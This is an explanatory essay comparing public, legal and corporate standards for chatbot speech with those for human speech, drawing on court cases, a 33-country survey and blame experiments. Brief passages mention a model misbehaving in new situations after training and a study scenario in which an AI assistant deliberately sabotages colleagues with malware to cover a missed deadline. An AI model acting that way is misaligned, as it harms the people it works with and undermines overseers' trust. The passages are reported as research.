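# Why AI speech is held to stricter standards than human speech

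## What is being compared, and four explanations

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are computer programs that write answers in ordinary language. The companies that run them, the governments that regulate them and the people who use them often object to words from a chatbot that they would let pass from a person. An asymmetry is a difference in what people tolerate when an AI system and a person say the same thing. Some asymmetries favour the AI system, and in some settings there is none. The apparent size of the difference depends a good deal on which person the chatbot is compared with.

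### One sentence, four speakers

The sentence "Catholics are too stupid to think for themselves" is offensive but lawful in the United States. The Constitution's First Amendment, which bars government from abridging freedom of speech, protects insults to a religion. Other countries set different limits.

An anonymous poster who puts the sentence on social media risks very little. The platform may delete the post or close the account, but the poster can open a new one the same day. The platform may also demote the post, so that it stays searchable but no longer appears in the feeds of people who were not looking for it (Brown, 2026, *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence*).

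A newspaper columnist publishes the sentence under their own name and so risks more. The editor may drop the column, and readers may cancel their subscriptions. But the state can do almost nothing. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the US Supreme Court struck down even a Florida law that required newspapers to print replies from candidates they had criticised.

A call-centre employee who says it to a customer will probably be fired within a week, and the First Amendment will not protect them, because it restrains governments, not private employers.

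When a chatbot says something offensive, the consequences fall on the company behind it, because the chatbot has no job or reputation to lose. The company therefore tries to prevent such statements in advance. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the rulebook for the models behind ChatGPT, bans "slurs, insults, and any language that demeans or dehumanizes" people for traits such as religion, race or disability. Neither users nor businesses building on the models can turn this rule off, but the models may quote hateful material in contexts such as a history lesson.

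The comparator is the human speaker against whom the AI is measured. A chatbot looks tightly restricted next to an anonymous poster, but there is hardly any difference to explain between it and a call-centre employee, since both are subject to a company rule against insulting people's religion. The employee may even face stricter rules. If a user describes himself as a short, balding professor and asks for a roast, OpenAI wants its model to make jokes about his height and hairline. Few call centres would let an employee do that, even if the customer asked.

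A dispute over an airline ticket shows the same thing in law. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot told him that customers could apply after travelling, within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Air Canada's policy did not allow this, and the company refused the refund. It argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including the chatbot. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ruled against the airline and ordered it to pay $812.02. The tribunal member wrote that the chatbot was just a part of the website, and that it made no difference whether the information came from a static page or a chatbot. In this case, then, the tribunal held the chatbot to the same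 standard as the company's own web pages.

A fair comparison also keeps the audience and the occasion the same. Comparing a private chatbot reply with a printed column changes both the speaker and the readership, so nobody can tell which made the difference. Even comparing identical content can mislead. Brown's example is a realistic AI-generated video of Donald Trump kowtowing to Xi Jinping. Before AI, hardly anyone could make such a realistic fake, but most people could accuse Trump in words. Brown therefore thinks a verbal accusation is a more relevant baseline than an equally realistic fake made without AI.

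### Law, company rules and opinion

Three kinds of standard apply to a chatbot's words, and they often lead to different judgments: law, company rules and public opinion. Law covers what a state may punish and what a court may make someone pay damages for. Company rules come in two sets. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) distinguishes the Model Spec, which describes how the model should behave, from the usage policies, which set out what people may do with it. Public opinion covers what people find objectionable and whom they blame for it.

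No general American law forbids any of the four speakers to say the sentence about Catholics, although courts haven't settled whether a chatbot's output is protected speech. The asymmetry in that example therefore comes from company rules and public reaction. Calling an OpenAI refusal a First Amendment violation confuses a company rule with a law. Still, the three standards affect one another. One of OpenAI's goals for its rulebook is to protect the company from "legal and reputational harm", so judges and journalists have some influence on what the model will write.

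Explaining an asymmetry is also easy to confuse with justifying it. If a company blocks a joke because it fears a bad headline, that fear explains the rule but doesn't show whether the rule is a good one. By contrast, *Truthful AI* (2021) argues that AI systems should meet higher standards of honesty than people, partly because an employee who lies may be personally liable and an AI system cannot be. That argument could justify a stricter standard even if no company ever wrote a rule with it in mind.

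### Who speaks when a chatbot speaks

A chatbot's words have several sources. An AI company first trains a program, the language model, on an enormous body of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). At this stage the model can continue almost any text in almost any voice, including a bigot's. The company then trains it further on conversations in which it plays only the assistant, and steers it towards the kind of answer the company wants.

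The model receives more instructions when someone uses the product. It may receive a message from the AI company, then one from the business that has built a service on the model (a shop with a customer-service bot, for instance), and then the user's prompt. The user often cannot see the first two. OpenAI ranks instructions from highest to lowest priority: its fixed rules, its adjustable instructions, the business's instructions, the user's instructions, and default habits that context can change without an explicit instruction. A fixed rule blocks requests for help with a bomb. The rule against abuse is only a default, so a user can set it aside by asking for a roast.

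None of this guarantees the result, because OpenAI concedes that training can accidentally teach behaviour that conflicts with its rulebook, and that a model can give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave wrongly in a new situation. So a chatbot may produce an offensive sentence that the company tried to prevent. Stanger and Schneier (2026) point out in *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not* that the user sees a chatbot's words before any employee has composed, checked or approved them.

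The speaker might be the model itself. Brown reports an argument by the philosophers Butlin and Viebahn that only someone open to sanction can assert anything. People stop trusting a faulty thermometer, but that isn't bad for the thermometer, and Butlin and Viebahn think the same is true of a language model. *Chatting with Bots* (2024) gives two reasons for the opposite view. People who complain that chatbots "hallucinate" already assume that some outputs present things as facts, and chatbots would be useless for many of their current tasks if their outputs were not informative often enough. The two positions are perhaps closer than they look, because a chatbot might present something as a fact even if no one could hold it to its word. Butlin and Viebahn's point seems more important for deciding who should answer for the words.

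That leaves the people around the model: the AI company that trained it, the user who wrote the prompt, and any business in between. Brown cites the philosopher Fisher for the view that users leave too many detailed choices to the model to count as sole authors of its output. The case is different when a user posts the text elsewhere, because the user is then usually endorsing it. At a panel of the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026), Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, noted that a chatbot's maker, its deployer and the designer of its safety policies can be three separate parties.

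Companies have not been consistent about this either. Stanger and Schneier recall that Google told American courts for two decades that its search results were its own opinion. But when a Minnesota company sued over an AI Overview, the AI-written summary at the top of a results page, Google answered that the system had merely summarised the web. The contrast is real, though theirs is an opinion piece and they picked their examples to make a case.

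Ordinary users disagree about who is responsible for a chatbot's behaviour. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) asked people about manipulative chatbot behaviour, and in a scenario where the chatbot's reasoning was opaque, 13 participants held the model responsible, 11 the company and 2 the user. These numbers are too small to show much beyond the disagreement. Participants in *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025) often blamed the human in the conversation, who could have walked away, while others blamed the programmer. When the experiments in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) added a developer to the chain of events, participants judged the human user less responsible but hardly changed their view of the AI. They still held the developer causally responsible even when they gave the AI a leading role.

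### Four explanations and a simpler rival

Scale is probably the most obvious explanation. A columnist's insult appears once, but a fault in a model with hundreds of millions of users recurs whenever someone types the prompt that triggers it. Persuasion also takes much less effort. Stanger and Schneier argue that free-speech law assumes speech is hard to produce and attention is plentiful, and that a system able to produce millions of tailored political messages an hour reverses both assumptions. If scale is what matters, people should be lenient towards a model that runs on one hobbyist's computer or a tool that a dozen colleagues share, and nearly as strict with a human broadcaster who reaches millions. The explanation fits less well when the complaint concerns one conversation, because a chatbot usually has an audience of one, and the scale comes from adding up many private exchanges.

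The corporate liability explanation is that AI speech is held to stricter standards because people can sue, fine or shame the company behind a chatbot, which they can rarely do to an anonymous poster. If so, standards should tighten after a company loses a lawsuit, loosen where a statute shields it, and be loosest for models that anyone can download and run with no company in charge. Google's results page offers a possible test. In 2026 a Munich court issued a temporary injunction over an AI Overview that had falsely tied two publishers to scams. Techdirt reported that the court treated the overview as Google's own content, not as a list of search results. If liability explains the strictness, Google should now police its summaries harder than the links below them, even though the same reader sees both. But almost any strict rule can be attributed to fear of bad press, so the explanation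 is only worth testing where a ruling or a change of law independently shows the company's exposure.

The perceived authority explanation is that listeners take a chatbot's words as more expert or more neutral than a person's. If they do, there is reason to be strict about medical advice or voting dates and relaxed about short stories. OpenAI's rules partly fit this explanation. The model should give general safety advice to a user who smells gas in the kitchen and add that it is not a trained professional, a disclaimer nobody expects from a neighbour. But under the 2025 rulebook, the model should also keep a steamy story about two people on a train free of explicit detail. No reader would mistake that story for expert advice, so there must be another reason for that rule.

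People judge speech partly by attribution of intent, the judgement of what a speaker meant. The sentence about Catholics might be a sincere insult, a line from a play or a bad joke among Catholic friends, and listeners condemn or excuse it accordingly. They have much less evidence for judging what a machine meant. This explanation therefore predicts that humans and machines will be blamed differently for the same words, but not which will be blamed more. A machine might be blamed less because it has no malice, or more because a bad day or a misjudged joke cannot excuse it. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) reviews earlier research with similarly mixed results. One study found less blame for the automated driver when both drivers in a shared human-and-machine team made a mistake, while another found more blame for automated drivers in every situation it tested. A third experiment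 found roughly similar blame for a human, a group and a robot.

The law offers a sharper test of whether intent explains the asymmetry, because only some legal claims depend on a state of mind. Moffatt won on negligent misrepresentation, which required a duty of care, a misleading statement, a lack of reasonable care, reasonable reliance and a loss. Nobody had to establish what the chatbot meant. If intent drives the asymmetry, the gap should be smaller in negligence cases and larger where a court must find malice or knowledge.

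A simpler explanation than any of the four is that silencing a machine seems to violate nobody's rights. The moderator of the Caucus Academy panel read out a text message from his wife, who had heard that the subject was free speech for AI and asked, "But it's not people?" Brown sets out a philosophical version, in which a right to speak would protect nothing because language models, on a popular view, are not conscious and have no interests. If this explanation is correct, people should be equally strict regardless of the system's size, the company's exposure, or whether the text is advice or fiction. They should become more tolerant only when a human being adopts the words.

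The usual reply is that the listener loses something. In *Free to Speak, Not to Listen*, on the blog of the American Philosophical Association, Brown points out that the European Convention on Human Rights protects the freedom to receive information as well as to impart it. The US Supreme Court acknowledged a similar right in 1972, when it said that the government's refusal of a visa to the Belgian Marxist Ernest Mandel involved the rights of the people who wanted to hear him. Corbin Barthold of NetChoice, a technology trade association, told the panel that Aristotle has no First Amendment rights because he is dead, but living people have a right to read him. But Brown adds that if citizens have a right to be well informed, governments might have a duty to regulate chatbots to secure it.

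The reply is strong against a government that bans an answer, but much weaker against a private company that declines to give one, and most refusals come from private companies. The reply also doesn't refute the rival as an explanation, because people who believe that silencing a chatbot harms nobody will tolerate strict rules for chatbots, whether or not the belief is true.

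## A 33-country survey on what people and AI may say

Many people think a person should be free to say things that an AI system should not be able to write. The broadest evidence comes from a survey of 33 countries by The Future of Free Speech (2025), a think tank at Vanderbilt University that campaigns for free expression. The polling company YouGov and its partners conducted the survey in October 2024. They questioned more than 52,000 people, according to reporter Angele Latham, which is about 1,600 per country on average.

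### What the survey asked and found

The think tank's index of support for free speech consists of eight questions about human speech. Three are about censorship in general. The first, as worded in The Future of Free Speech's *Global Survey 2025* (2025), is "It is important that people can say what they want without government censorship", and the other two are similar statements about the news media and the internet. The remaining five are about particular kinds of statement: criticism of the government, offence to religion, offence to minority groups, support for homosexual relationships and insults to the national flag.

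The 2024 survey added questions on generative AI, meaning programs that produce text, images or video on request. The Indian news site The Wire printed one of the charts, which shows the percentage of respondents "who think generative AI should be able to create" various kinds of content, including material offensive to religion or to minorities, insults to the flag, and deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings) of politicians.

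Average support for human speech across the eight questions ranged from 54% in the least tolerant country to 88% in the most tolerant. Support for AI content was much lower. Jacob Mchangama, the think tank's executive director, described the AI results in *People want AI regulation — but they don't trust the regulators*, an article for the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), an American free-speech group. In every country, fewer than half of respondents supported AI content that might offend religious beliefs or insult the flag. Support for political deepfakes did not exceed 38% in any country.

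Reason's *Survey*, a magazine article on the results, gives figures for the United States. Speech that offends religion would be allowed by 80% of Donald Trump's voters and 74% of Kamala Harris's. Fewer than half of Americans would let AI produce such content, so the gap between what they would allow people and AI to say is probably 25 points or more, if people who didn't vote think roughly as voters do. Only 21.5% would tolerate AI deepfakes of politicians. Mchangama told Latham that a majority of Americans would let a person insult the flag and a much smaller share would let AI do it. Among Americans aged 18 to 34, however, NextShark's *Less young Americans support free speech, global survey finds* reports that 43% would let people insult the flag, down from 71% in 2021.

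In some countries the gap may be small or absent. An earlier round of the survey, published by the think tank Justitia as *Who Cares about Free Speech?* (2021), asked whether the government should be able to restrict offensive statements about the respondent's own religion or beliefs. According to The Business Standard's *People want free speech—for themselves*, 37% said yes in the United Kingdom and France, 47% in Germany, 73% in Turkey and 75% in Pakistan. So at most 63% of Britons and 53% of Germans rejected such a power. If opinion stayed roughly the same until 2024, Germans may have been only a few points more tolerant of such statements from people than from AI, and most respondents in Turkey and Pakistan would have objected to both. NextShark lists Pakistan among the countries most permissive towards AI-generated speech, so Pakistanis could even be more tolerant of these statements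 from AI than from people.

The countries ranked in a different order on deepfakes than on human speech. The table shows the index scores from The Future of Free Speech and The Wire next to what The Wire and Reason reported about deepfakes.

| Country | Support for human speech (index score and place among 33) | Willingness to allow AI deepfakes of politicians |
|---|---|---|
| Hungary | 85.50 (3rd) | among the highest |
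| Venezuela | 81.76 (5th) | among the lowest |
| United Kingdom | 80.90 (7th) | among the lowest |
| United States | 80.67 (9th) | 21.5% |
| Germany | 74.76 (15th) | among the lowest |
| India | 62.63 (24th) | among the highest |

Countries rank differently on tolerance for deepfakes than on tolerance for human speech. The five that The Wire names as most tolerant of deepfakes (India, Hungary, Indonesia, Taiwan and South Korea) have an average rank of 17th on the index, while the five it names as least tolerant (Venezuela, Chile, France, the United Kingdom and Germany) average 9th. If respondents had started from their tolerance for human speech and reduced it because a machine was involved, the two rankings would be similar. Ten countries are not many, but the survey's report also concluded that opinions about deepfakes seem to follow "a different logic".

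### Regulating AI and regulating social media

Respondents also wanted tighter control of generative AI than of social media. Mchangama writes that in every country except Taiwan, at least a plurality wanted both governments and tech companies to regulate AI. Larger shares preferred no regulation, or regulation by the companies alone, for social media than for AI. In the United States, 53% supported government regulation of AI-generated speech.

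This comparison is fairer than the first in one respect, because both sides involve the products of large companies. It also casts some doubt on scale as an explanation. The Rabat Plan of Action, a United Nations guide to telling incitement to hatred from protected speech, includes a test of how widely the words spread. Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt argue that spread is probably less worrying with generative AI than with social media. Respondents who cared mainly about how widely speech spreads should therefore have been stricter about social media, though they may have been imagining someone posting a chatbot's output.

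It is less clear that the answers were about speech. Respondents asked about "regulating generative AI" could have been thinking of jobs or privacy as easily as insults to a flag. Americans also accept limits on human posts when asked about a specific harm. In a survey reported by Reason (2025), 52% wanted the government to restrict extremely violent content online even at some cost to freedom of information, almost the same share as the 53% who wanted it to regulate AI speech. The questions are too different for a strict comparison, but mentioning violence may matter about as much as mentioning AI.

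People can also dislike a kind of content without wanting officials to police it. Venezuelans were among the least tolerant of deepfakes, yet Newsreel Asia's *Where Does India Stand in Free Speech Ranking?* (2025) lists Venezuela, India and Pakistan as countries where a significant share of people wanted no regulation of generative AI. People whose government censors its critics have an obvious reason to hold both views.

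### Whether the two sets of questions match

The human and AI questions differed in more than the speaker. The human questions are largely about the state. The 2021 version was about the government's power to restrict a statement, and the think tank still describes the 2024 answers as willingness to let the government prevent it. The AI question is about what a program should be able to create, and it doesn't specify who would prevent it. A respondent could think it wrong for the government to fine a neighbour for mocking the flag, but reasonable for OpenAI to sell a chatbot that won't mock it. The same respondent might let a call centre forbid its staff to mock the flag. Their answers would show an asymmetry in the survey, even though they hold a company's chatbot and its staff to the same standard.

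The deepfake question has no human counterpart. The survey asked whether people may criticise the government, but not whether they may forge a video of a minister with ordinary editing software. FIRE's *Voters strongly support prioritizing freedom of speech in potential AI regulation* (2025) gives some idea of what the answer would be. It reports a Morning Consult poll of 2,005 registered American voters, conducted on 13–15 May 2025. Two-thirds said it would be unacceptable to use AI to make a realistic advertisement that shows a candidate at an event they never attended. But 39% also said it would be unacceptable for a campaign to use "any digital software, including AI" to hide a candidate's wrinkles, while 29% called this acceptable. Some of the hostility to deepfakes is therefore probably hostility to deceptive pictures, whatever tool made them.

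The word "AI" may suggest deception even when a question doesn't mention it. In YouGov's *Trust or trepidation* (2025), 65% of Britons were concerned about misinformation and deepfakes from generative AI. When asked about "AI content that insults the flag", a respondent with that worry may picture a fake photograph of a politician burning it, or thousands of automated posts, rather than the one angry citizen suggested by the question about human speech. YouGov also found that seven in ten Britons trust AI-generated news less than news by people. This counts against perceived authority as an explanation of the 33-country results, since people who distrust AI text are unlikely to restrict it because it impresses them, though they might still fear that it impresses others.

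The think tank's summary also doesn't describe any random assignment. It presents the AI questions as an addition to the human ones, not as an alternative version for half the sample. If the same person answers both, someone who has just agreed that people should be allowed to insult the flag may assume, when asked the same about AI, that the pollster expects a different answer.

A cleaner experiment would use one text, such as a four-line poem mocking the national flag, and randomly divide respondents into three groups. Researchers would tell the first group that a person wrote the poem, the second that a person wrote it with a chatbot's help, and the third that a chatbot wrote it at a user's request. They would ask every group the same question about the same institution, such as whether the government should be able to ban the poem, and specify whether the poem stayed in a private chat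 or appeared in public. They could then change one detail at a time, raising the number of copies from one to a million to test the effect of scale, or naming the company behind the chatbot to test the effect of corporate liability.

The experiment would also need to describe the human writer. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) cites a meta-analysis by Jussupow and colleagues on why people reject algorithms, which found that the aversion was strongest when the human alternative was an expert or someone close to the user. That research concerned trust in advice and decisions, not tolerance of insults, but it suggests that describing the writer only as "a person" would be too vague.

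The second group would be especially informative, because people seem to give more lenient answers about people who use AI than about what AI may create. When voters in FIRE's poll had to choose, 47% prioritized protecting free speech in politics and 37% prioritized stopping deceptive content (Mchangama's article gives the second figure as 41%). 81% were concerned that officials would abuse rules on election-related AI content to suppress criticism. But 60% thought that sharing AI-generated content did more harm to elections than government regulation of it did. Voters split evenly on whether AI differs fundamentally from other forms of speech and so needs different rules.

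FIRE repeated the exercise with 1,000 Americans in January 2026. *Americans overwhelmingly want free speech protected in AI regulation* (2026) reports that 72% were at least somewhat concerned about the everyday use of AI, and 72% about the government regulating human-made expression that uses AI. FIRE campaigns against such regulation, and people find it hard to tell a pollster that free speech doesn't matter. Even so, the results fit the simpler alternative to the four explanations, which is that people worry less about silencing a machine than about silencing a person who uses one.

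### What users want a chatbot to refuse

The survey asked respondents which items on a list of offensive things AI should be able to make. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale instead analysed open-ended answers from 1,500 English-speaking online workers in 75 countries, who had each written a few sentences on how an AI language model should behave and what they did not want to see from it. Almost half (49%) asked for truthfulness, and no more than a quarter asked for any other value. Some wanted guardrails, the restrictions that companies build into a chatbot, while others rejected them, at times as "political correctness" or "censorship".

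Opposition to offensive AI content therefore looks much weaker when respondents aren't prompted with it. But the answers averaged only 40 words, so people who didn't mention guardrails may simply have thought of something else first. Two people who sorted the same sample of answers into categories also agreed only moderately. Respondents often distinguished between what a chatbot should do by default and what it should do if asked, and this distinction may be more useful than the percentages. The question of what AI "should be able to create" doesn't capture it. A person who doesn't want a chatbot to volunteer jokes about a religion may be content for it to write one on request.

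Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, tested how people react when a chatbot refuses their own requests. The 480 participants each put eight requests to chatbots and rated the replies. Every request came with a harmless or malicious motive. In one example, the user wants some classic jokes, either for a light-hearted coffee-table book or to rework into something offensive. The researchers had prepared five kinds of reply: a flat refusal, a refusal with reasons, a suggestion of a safer topic, a vague answer without usable details, and a full answer.

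Participants preferred the full answer even when their instructions gave them a malicious motive. Their next choice was the vague answer, which cut negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. Motive hardly affected the ratings, which depended most on whether the reply matched what the participant had expected.

People may want different things from AI as users than they do as citizens. Someone can tell YouGov that AI should not produce offensive jokes and still be annoyed when a chatbot refuses to tell one. But participants in the experiment were acting out assigned motives, and no real person would be hurt by the joke. Every reply also came from a chatbot, so the experiment can't show whether people would resent the same refusal more or less if it came from a librarian.

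### Limits on a product and limits on people

Mchangama reads the survey as a warning. He contrasts "User Empowerment", which treats generative AI as a neutral tool and legally punishes people who use it for fraud or harassment, with "Preemptive Safetyism", which blocks some speech before anyone has produced it. He thinks the public is comfortable with the second approach, and fears that governments will use this to make companies control what people can read and write. He argues that as AI becomes part of search engines, email and word processors, limits on AI increasingly limit its users. His example of where this leads is China, where chatbots such as DeepSeek must enforce "core socialist values" and avoid subjects such as Tiananmen.

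Companies outside China have recently become less restrictive, and Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi (2025) found that outright refusals had become rare. The public doesn't clearly share Mchangama's premise. In Verasight's *Americans are split on whether generative AI is neutral*, a June 2025 survey of 1,000 American adults, 35.4% called generative AI a neutral tool and 25.9% were unsure.

The reply to Mchangama is that people can want limits on a product without wanting limits on people. A parent who buys a children's dictionary without swear words isn't trying to stop anyone from swearing. Likewise, a respondent who thinks ChatGPT should not insult the flag leaves citizens free to do so, and the index suggests that most respondents support that freedom. On this view, the survey measures how people want a commercial service to behave and is not evidence that support for free speech is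 weakening.

The reply seems right about a company's own rules. A user whose chatbot declines to mock the flag can write the line unaided or try another chatbot. The reply works less well for a law that binds every chatbot, because then no other chatbot will help. Many respondents did want governments involved. The user loses most when the content is hard to make without AI, as with Brown's realistic video of a president. Bills against political deepfakes in several American states go further, since a law that makes it a crime to publish such a video punishes the person who publishes it.

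## Experiments that compare blame for people and machines

Psychologists have often run the kind of randomized comparison that the 33-country survey lacked, though nearly always about actions rather than speech. Participants are randomly assigned to read a short story in which either a person or a machine commits a wrong. They then rate how wrong the action was, how intentional it was and how much blame the agent deserves. Only the description of the agent changes between versions, so it must be the cause of any reliable difference in the ratings.

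*How Humans Judge Machines* (Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues, 2021) is a book that contains the largest collection of these experiments. It reports how 5,904 people in the United States responded to dozens of stories, with about 150 to 200 people reading each version. In one story, a tsunami is approaching a town of 10,000, and either a politician or an algorithm can save half the town for certain or try to evacuate everyone with a 50% chance of success. When the gamble failed, participants liked the politician more than the algorithm, thought the politician's decision more moral, and were more likely to say they would have done the same. When the decision-maker took the safe option, participants judged the two about equally. The difference in how people judge a politician and an algorithm can therefore be large or almost absent, depending on what happens in the story.

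Reading a paragraph about a flooded town is not the same as living in one. Hidalgo and colleagues reply that people will mostly encounter machines' misdeeds as stories, in the news or on social media. That seems a fair defence when studying public opinion about AI, but a weaker one when studying the reactions of people whom a machine has harmed.

### Crashes, hiring and sabotage

People usually blame machine drivers more than human ones. In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021) gave 198 people six stories in which a driver's mistake causes a crash, and gave another 317 people five such stories. Participants in both studies blamed the machine slightly more. The test statistics imply that whether the driver was a human or a machine explained about 2–3% of the variation in blame. The road situation mattered far more. In the second study, blame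 averaged about 73 out of 100 for mistakes in simple situations and 47 in complex ones.

These participants thought the machine was more likely than the human to make a mistake. This counts against the obvious explanation that people expect machines to drive better and are disappointed when they don't. Franklin and colleagues suggest that people may hold machines to a higher standard even while thinking they drive worse, but the researchers had no data that could settle the question.

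In *Road rage against the machine* (2025), the language model GPT-4 rated machine drivers as more blameworthy than human drivers for identical harm, while the older GPT-3.5 did not do so consistently. Human participants also showed this bias in a newly written crash story.

Results from moral dilemmas are less consistent. *New scientific findings highlight the complexity of moral judgments of AI agents* (Hedrih, 2023) describes three experiments that Yuyan Zhang and colleagues in China ran on university students. In the first, 195 students read about a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one. They blamed an AI more than a human, whether or not it diverted the trolley. In the second, 194 students read a version in which the only way to save the five is to push somebody off a bridge, and it made no difference whether the agent was human or AI. A third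 experiment with 236 students again found more blame for the AI's action in the first dilemma and no difference in the second. The researchers' explanation is that pushing someone to their death provokes such a strong reaction that people pay little attention to who did it.

People tend to judge discrimination more harshly when a human does it than when an algorithm does. In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues ran eight studies on bias against women in hiring. More than 3,900 people took part, according to the blog post *We're More Comfortable With Discrimination When It Is Done By Algorithms*. In the first study, participants read that either a human-resources specialist or an algorithm had marked down CVs containing phrases such as "women's chess club captain". The story was based on a real Amazon tool that had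 done this.

Across the studies, participants were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated, because they attributed less prejudice to it. They were also less inclined to hold the company responsible or legally liable. A company also gained less credit when an algorithm reduced inequality than when its employees did. People may react similarly to decisions that go against them personally. In *For Me or Against Me?*, participants took an unfavourable decision better if it came from AI, because they thought AI was fairer.

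There is contrary evidence about prejudice. In a conference poster, *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans*, Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson (2022) reported four studies with 1,252 participants, who thought an algorithm was more motivated by sexism than a human who had discriminated in the same way. People may sometimes have the programmers in mind. In one of Bigman and colleagues' studies, participants were more outraged at a biased algorithm if its programmers were men at a company known for sexism.

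In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) added a corporation to the comparison. Their 513 participants read about a decision that put others at risk, such as using a fertilizer that pollutes groundwater. When harm followed, participants blamed the AI less than they blamed either the human or the corporation. Stuart and Kneer think that people who see a bad outcome look for someone other than the machine to hold responsible, such as its maker.

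*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) describes the experiments closest to the case of an office chatbot. In the scenario, a human or AI assistant deliberately downloads malicious software at work to have an excuse for missing a deadline, and colleagues get into trouble because of it. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how likely the assistant was to do various immoral things. In the first study, with 720 participants, the human scored 5.30 and the chatbot 4.53. In the second, with 684 participants and an assistant named Ezal, the human scored 5.58 and the AI 5.17. The paper's text describes the chatbot in the first study as judged more harshly than the human, but its averages show that participants judged the human more harshly.

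The double standard in the title concerns how one wrongdoer affects people's judgments of others of its kind. In the second study, reading about the AI's sabotage raised the same score for AIs in general from 2.51 to 3.61. Reading about the human's sabotage barely changed the score for humans in general, from 4.05 to 4.15. People seem to treat one AI as a sample of all AIs. But the difference depends heavily on which humans AIs are compared with. When the first study asked about human personal assistants instead of all humans, one bad assistant did damage the reputation of the others, and the effect was not reliably smaller than for chatbots. Even after reading about the sabotage, participants in the second study thought AIs in general were less likely to behave immorally than humans in general.

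If the same thing happens with speech, a slur from one company's chatbot could embarrass all the other companies. That would give the industry a reason for caution that an individual columnist doesn't have, though a newspaper might.

*Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) reports three studies, with 628 participants in total, in which a human and a machine acted independently in the same event, set in driving, medicine or war. Participants blamed whichever agent had broken a norm, and they blamed it equally whether it was the human or the machine. In the third study, the more they blamed one agent, the less they blamed the other. Studies of about 200 people each could miss a gap as small as the one Franklin and colleagues found. People may also find it easier to apply one standard when judging both agents together.

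| Study | The wrong | Participants | Whom they judged more harshly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franklin and colleagues | driving mistakes that cause a crash | 198 and 317 | the machine |
| Zhang and colleagues, reported by Hedrih | letting one person or five die | 195, 194 and 236 | the AI in the trolley dilemma, neither on the footbridge |
| Meier and colleagues | broken norms in driving, medicine and war | 628 | neither |
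| Stuart and Kneer | decisions that put others at risk | 513 | the human and the corporation |
| Bigman and colleagues | discrimination in hiring | more than 3,900 | the human |
| Manoli and colleagues | sabotage at work | 720 and 684 | the human, as an individual |

The studies disagree partly because they looked at different kinds of wrongdoing. Hidalgo and colleagues found a similar division among their own stories, in which people judged machines more harshly for physical harm and humans more harshly for unfairness. The studies also measured different forms of moral judgment, including outrage at a biased manager, blame for a crash and a guess about whether an assistant would break the law. A machine could do well on one and badly on another.

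People may also think that different norms apply to humans and machines, so the same action could break the norm for one but not the other and draw unequal blame. Hidalgo and colleagues describe an earlier study in which a repairman or a repair robot could divert a runaway train in a mine so that it killed one miner instead of four. People blamed the repairman for diverting it and the robot for not diverting it. When Hidalgo and colleagues repeated the experiment with 200 people, the difference was slight and not statistically significant. The idea is still useful for speech, because people might expect a chatbot to stay neutral and a columnist to take sides.

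### Intentions and outcomes

Hidalgo and colleagues conclude that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes. Readers of their scenarios make more allowances for a driver who hits a pedestrian while swerving to avoid a falling tree than for a driverless car that does the same, possibly because they see the driver as unlucky but the car as defective.

The claim rests on a statistical model of more than 27,000 individual responses. For each story, participants had rated its wrongness (W), its harm (H) and how intentional it was (I). The researchers then fitted the same equation to the ratings of humans and of machines, separately:

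W = B₁H + B₂I + B₃(H × I)

The B's are weights estimated from the data. The first two terms let harm and intention each add to wrongness separately. The third lets a given harm count for more when it looks deliberate. The fullest version also adjusts for some people judging everything severely. Scientific American's *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines* explains that the wrongness of machines' actions increased almost entirely with harm, while the wrongness of humans' actions increased mainly when harm and intention were both high.

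Participants also tended to see either a lot of intention or very little in human actions, and a moderate amount in machines' actions. This helps the human in an accident but hurts them in a case of discrimination. In the crash stories, participants thought the driverless car had acted slightly more intentionally than the human driver.

The slogan exaggerates how differently people judged humans and machines. They judged both mostly by outcomes, though for humans, intention modestly changed how much the outcome counted. Harm alone explained more than 40% of the variation in wrongness for both, while intention alone explained 2% at most. Harm, intention and the interaction between them together explained 48% for humans and 43% for machines. The model also treats harm and intention as inputs, even though both ratings changed with the type of agent. Hidalgo and colleagues call this a "heroic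 assumption", meaning one that even its users don't believe.

In other experiments, intention had little effect even on judgments of humans. In *Do Intentions Influence Judgments in Human–AI Decision-Making?*, Merz and Terrucha used a game in which a human or an AI divides something fairly or unfairly, sometimes unintentionally, and participants can punish the result. In their preliminary results, punishment depended mainly on the outcome, and intentions had only a marginal effect when the decision-maker was human. When the outcome was unintended, punishment did not differ significantly between humans and AIs.

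The other half of the slogan also has problems. In *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), the perceived harm of an AI system's action had only a small effect on how much people blamed the system, and their general view of such systems mattered more. Harm had a stronger influence on blame for the system's user, and unfairness on blame for its developer. This doesn't quite contradict Hidalgo and colleagues, because someone can think a machine did something terribly wrong and still not blame it.

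### Mind perception and the company's share

Whether people blame a machine depends partly on mind perception, which is how far they see it as able to think, plan and feel. Psychologists usually divide mind perception into agency, which covers planning and self-control, and experience, which covers feelings such as pain and pleasure. Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025) measured both in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*. They recruited 975 Americans, chosen to match the population by age, sex and ethnicity, and showed each participant 13 of 26 entities. The 26 included 14 AI systems, a rock, an ant, a corporation and an adult human.

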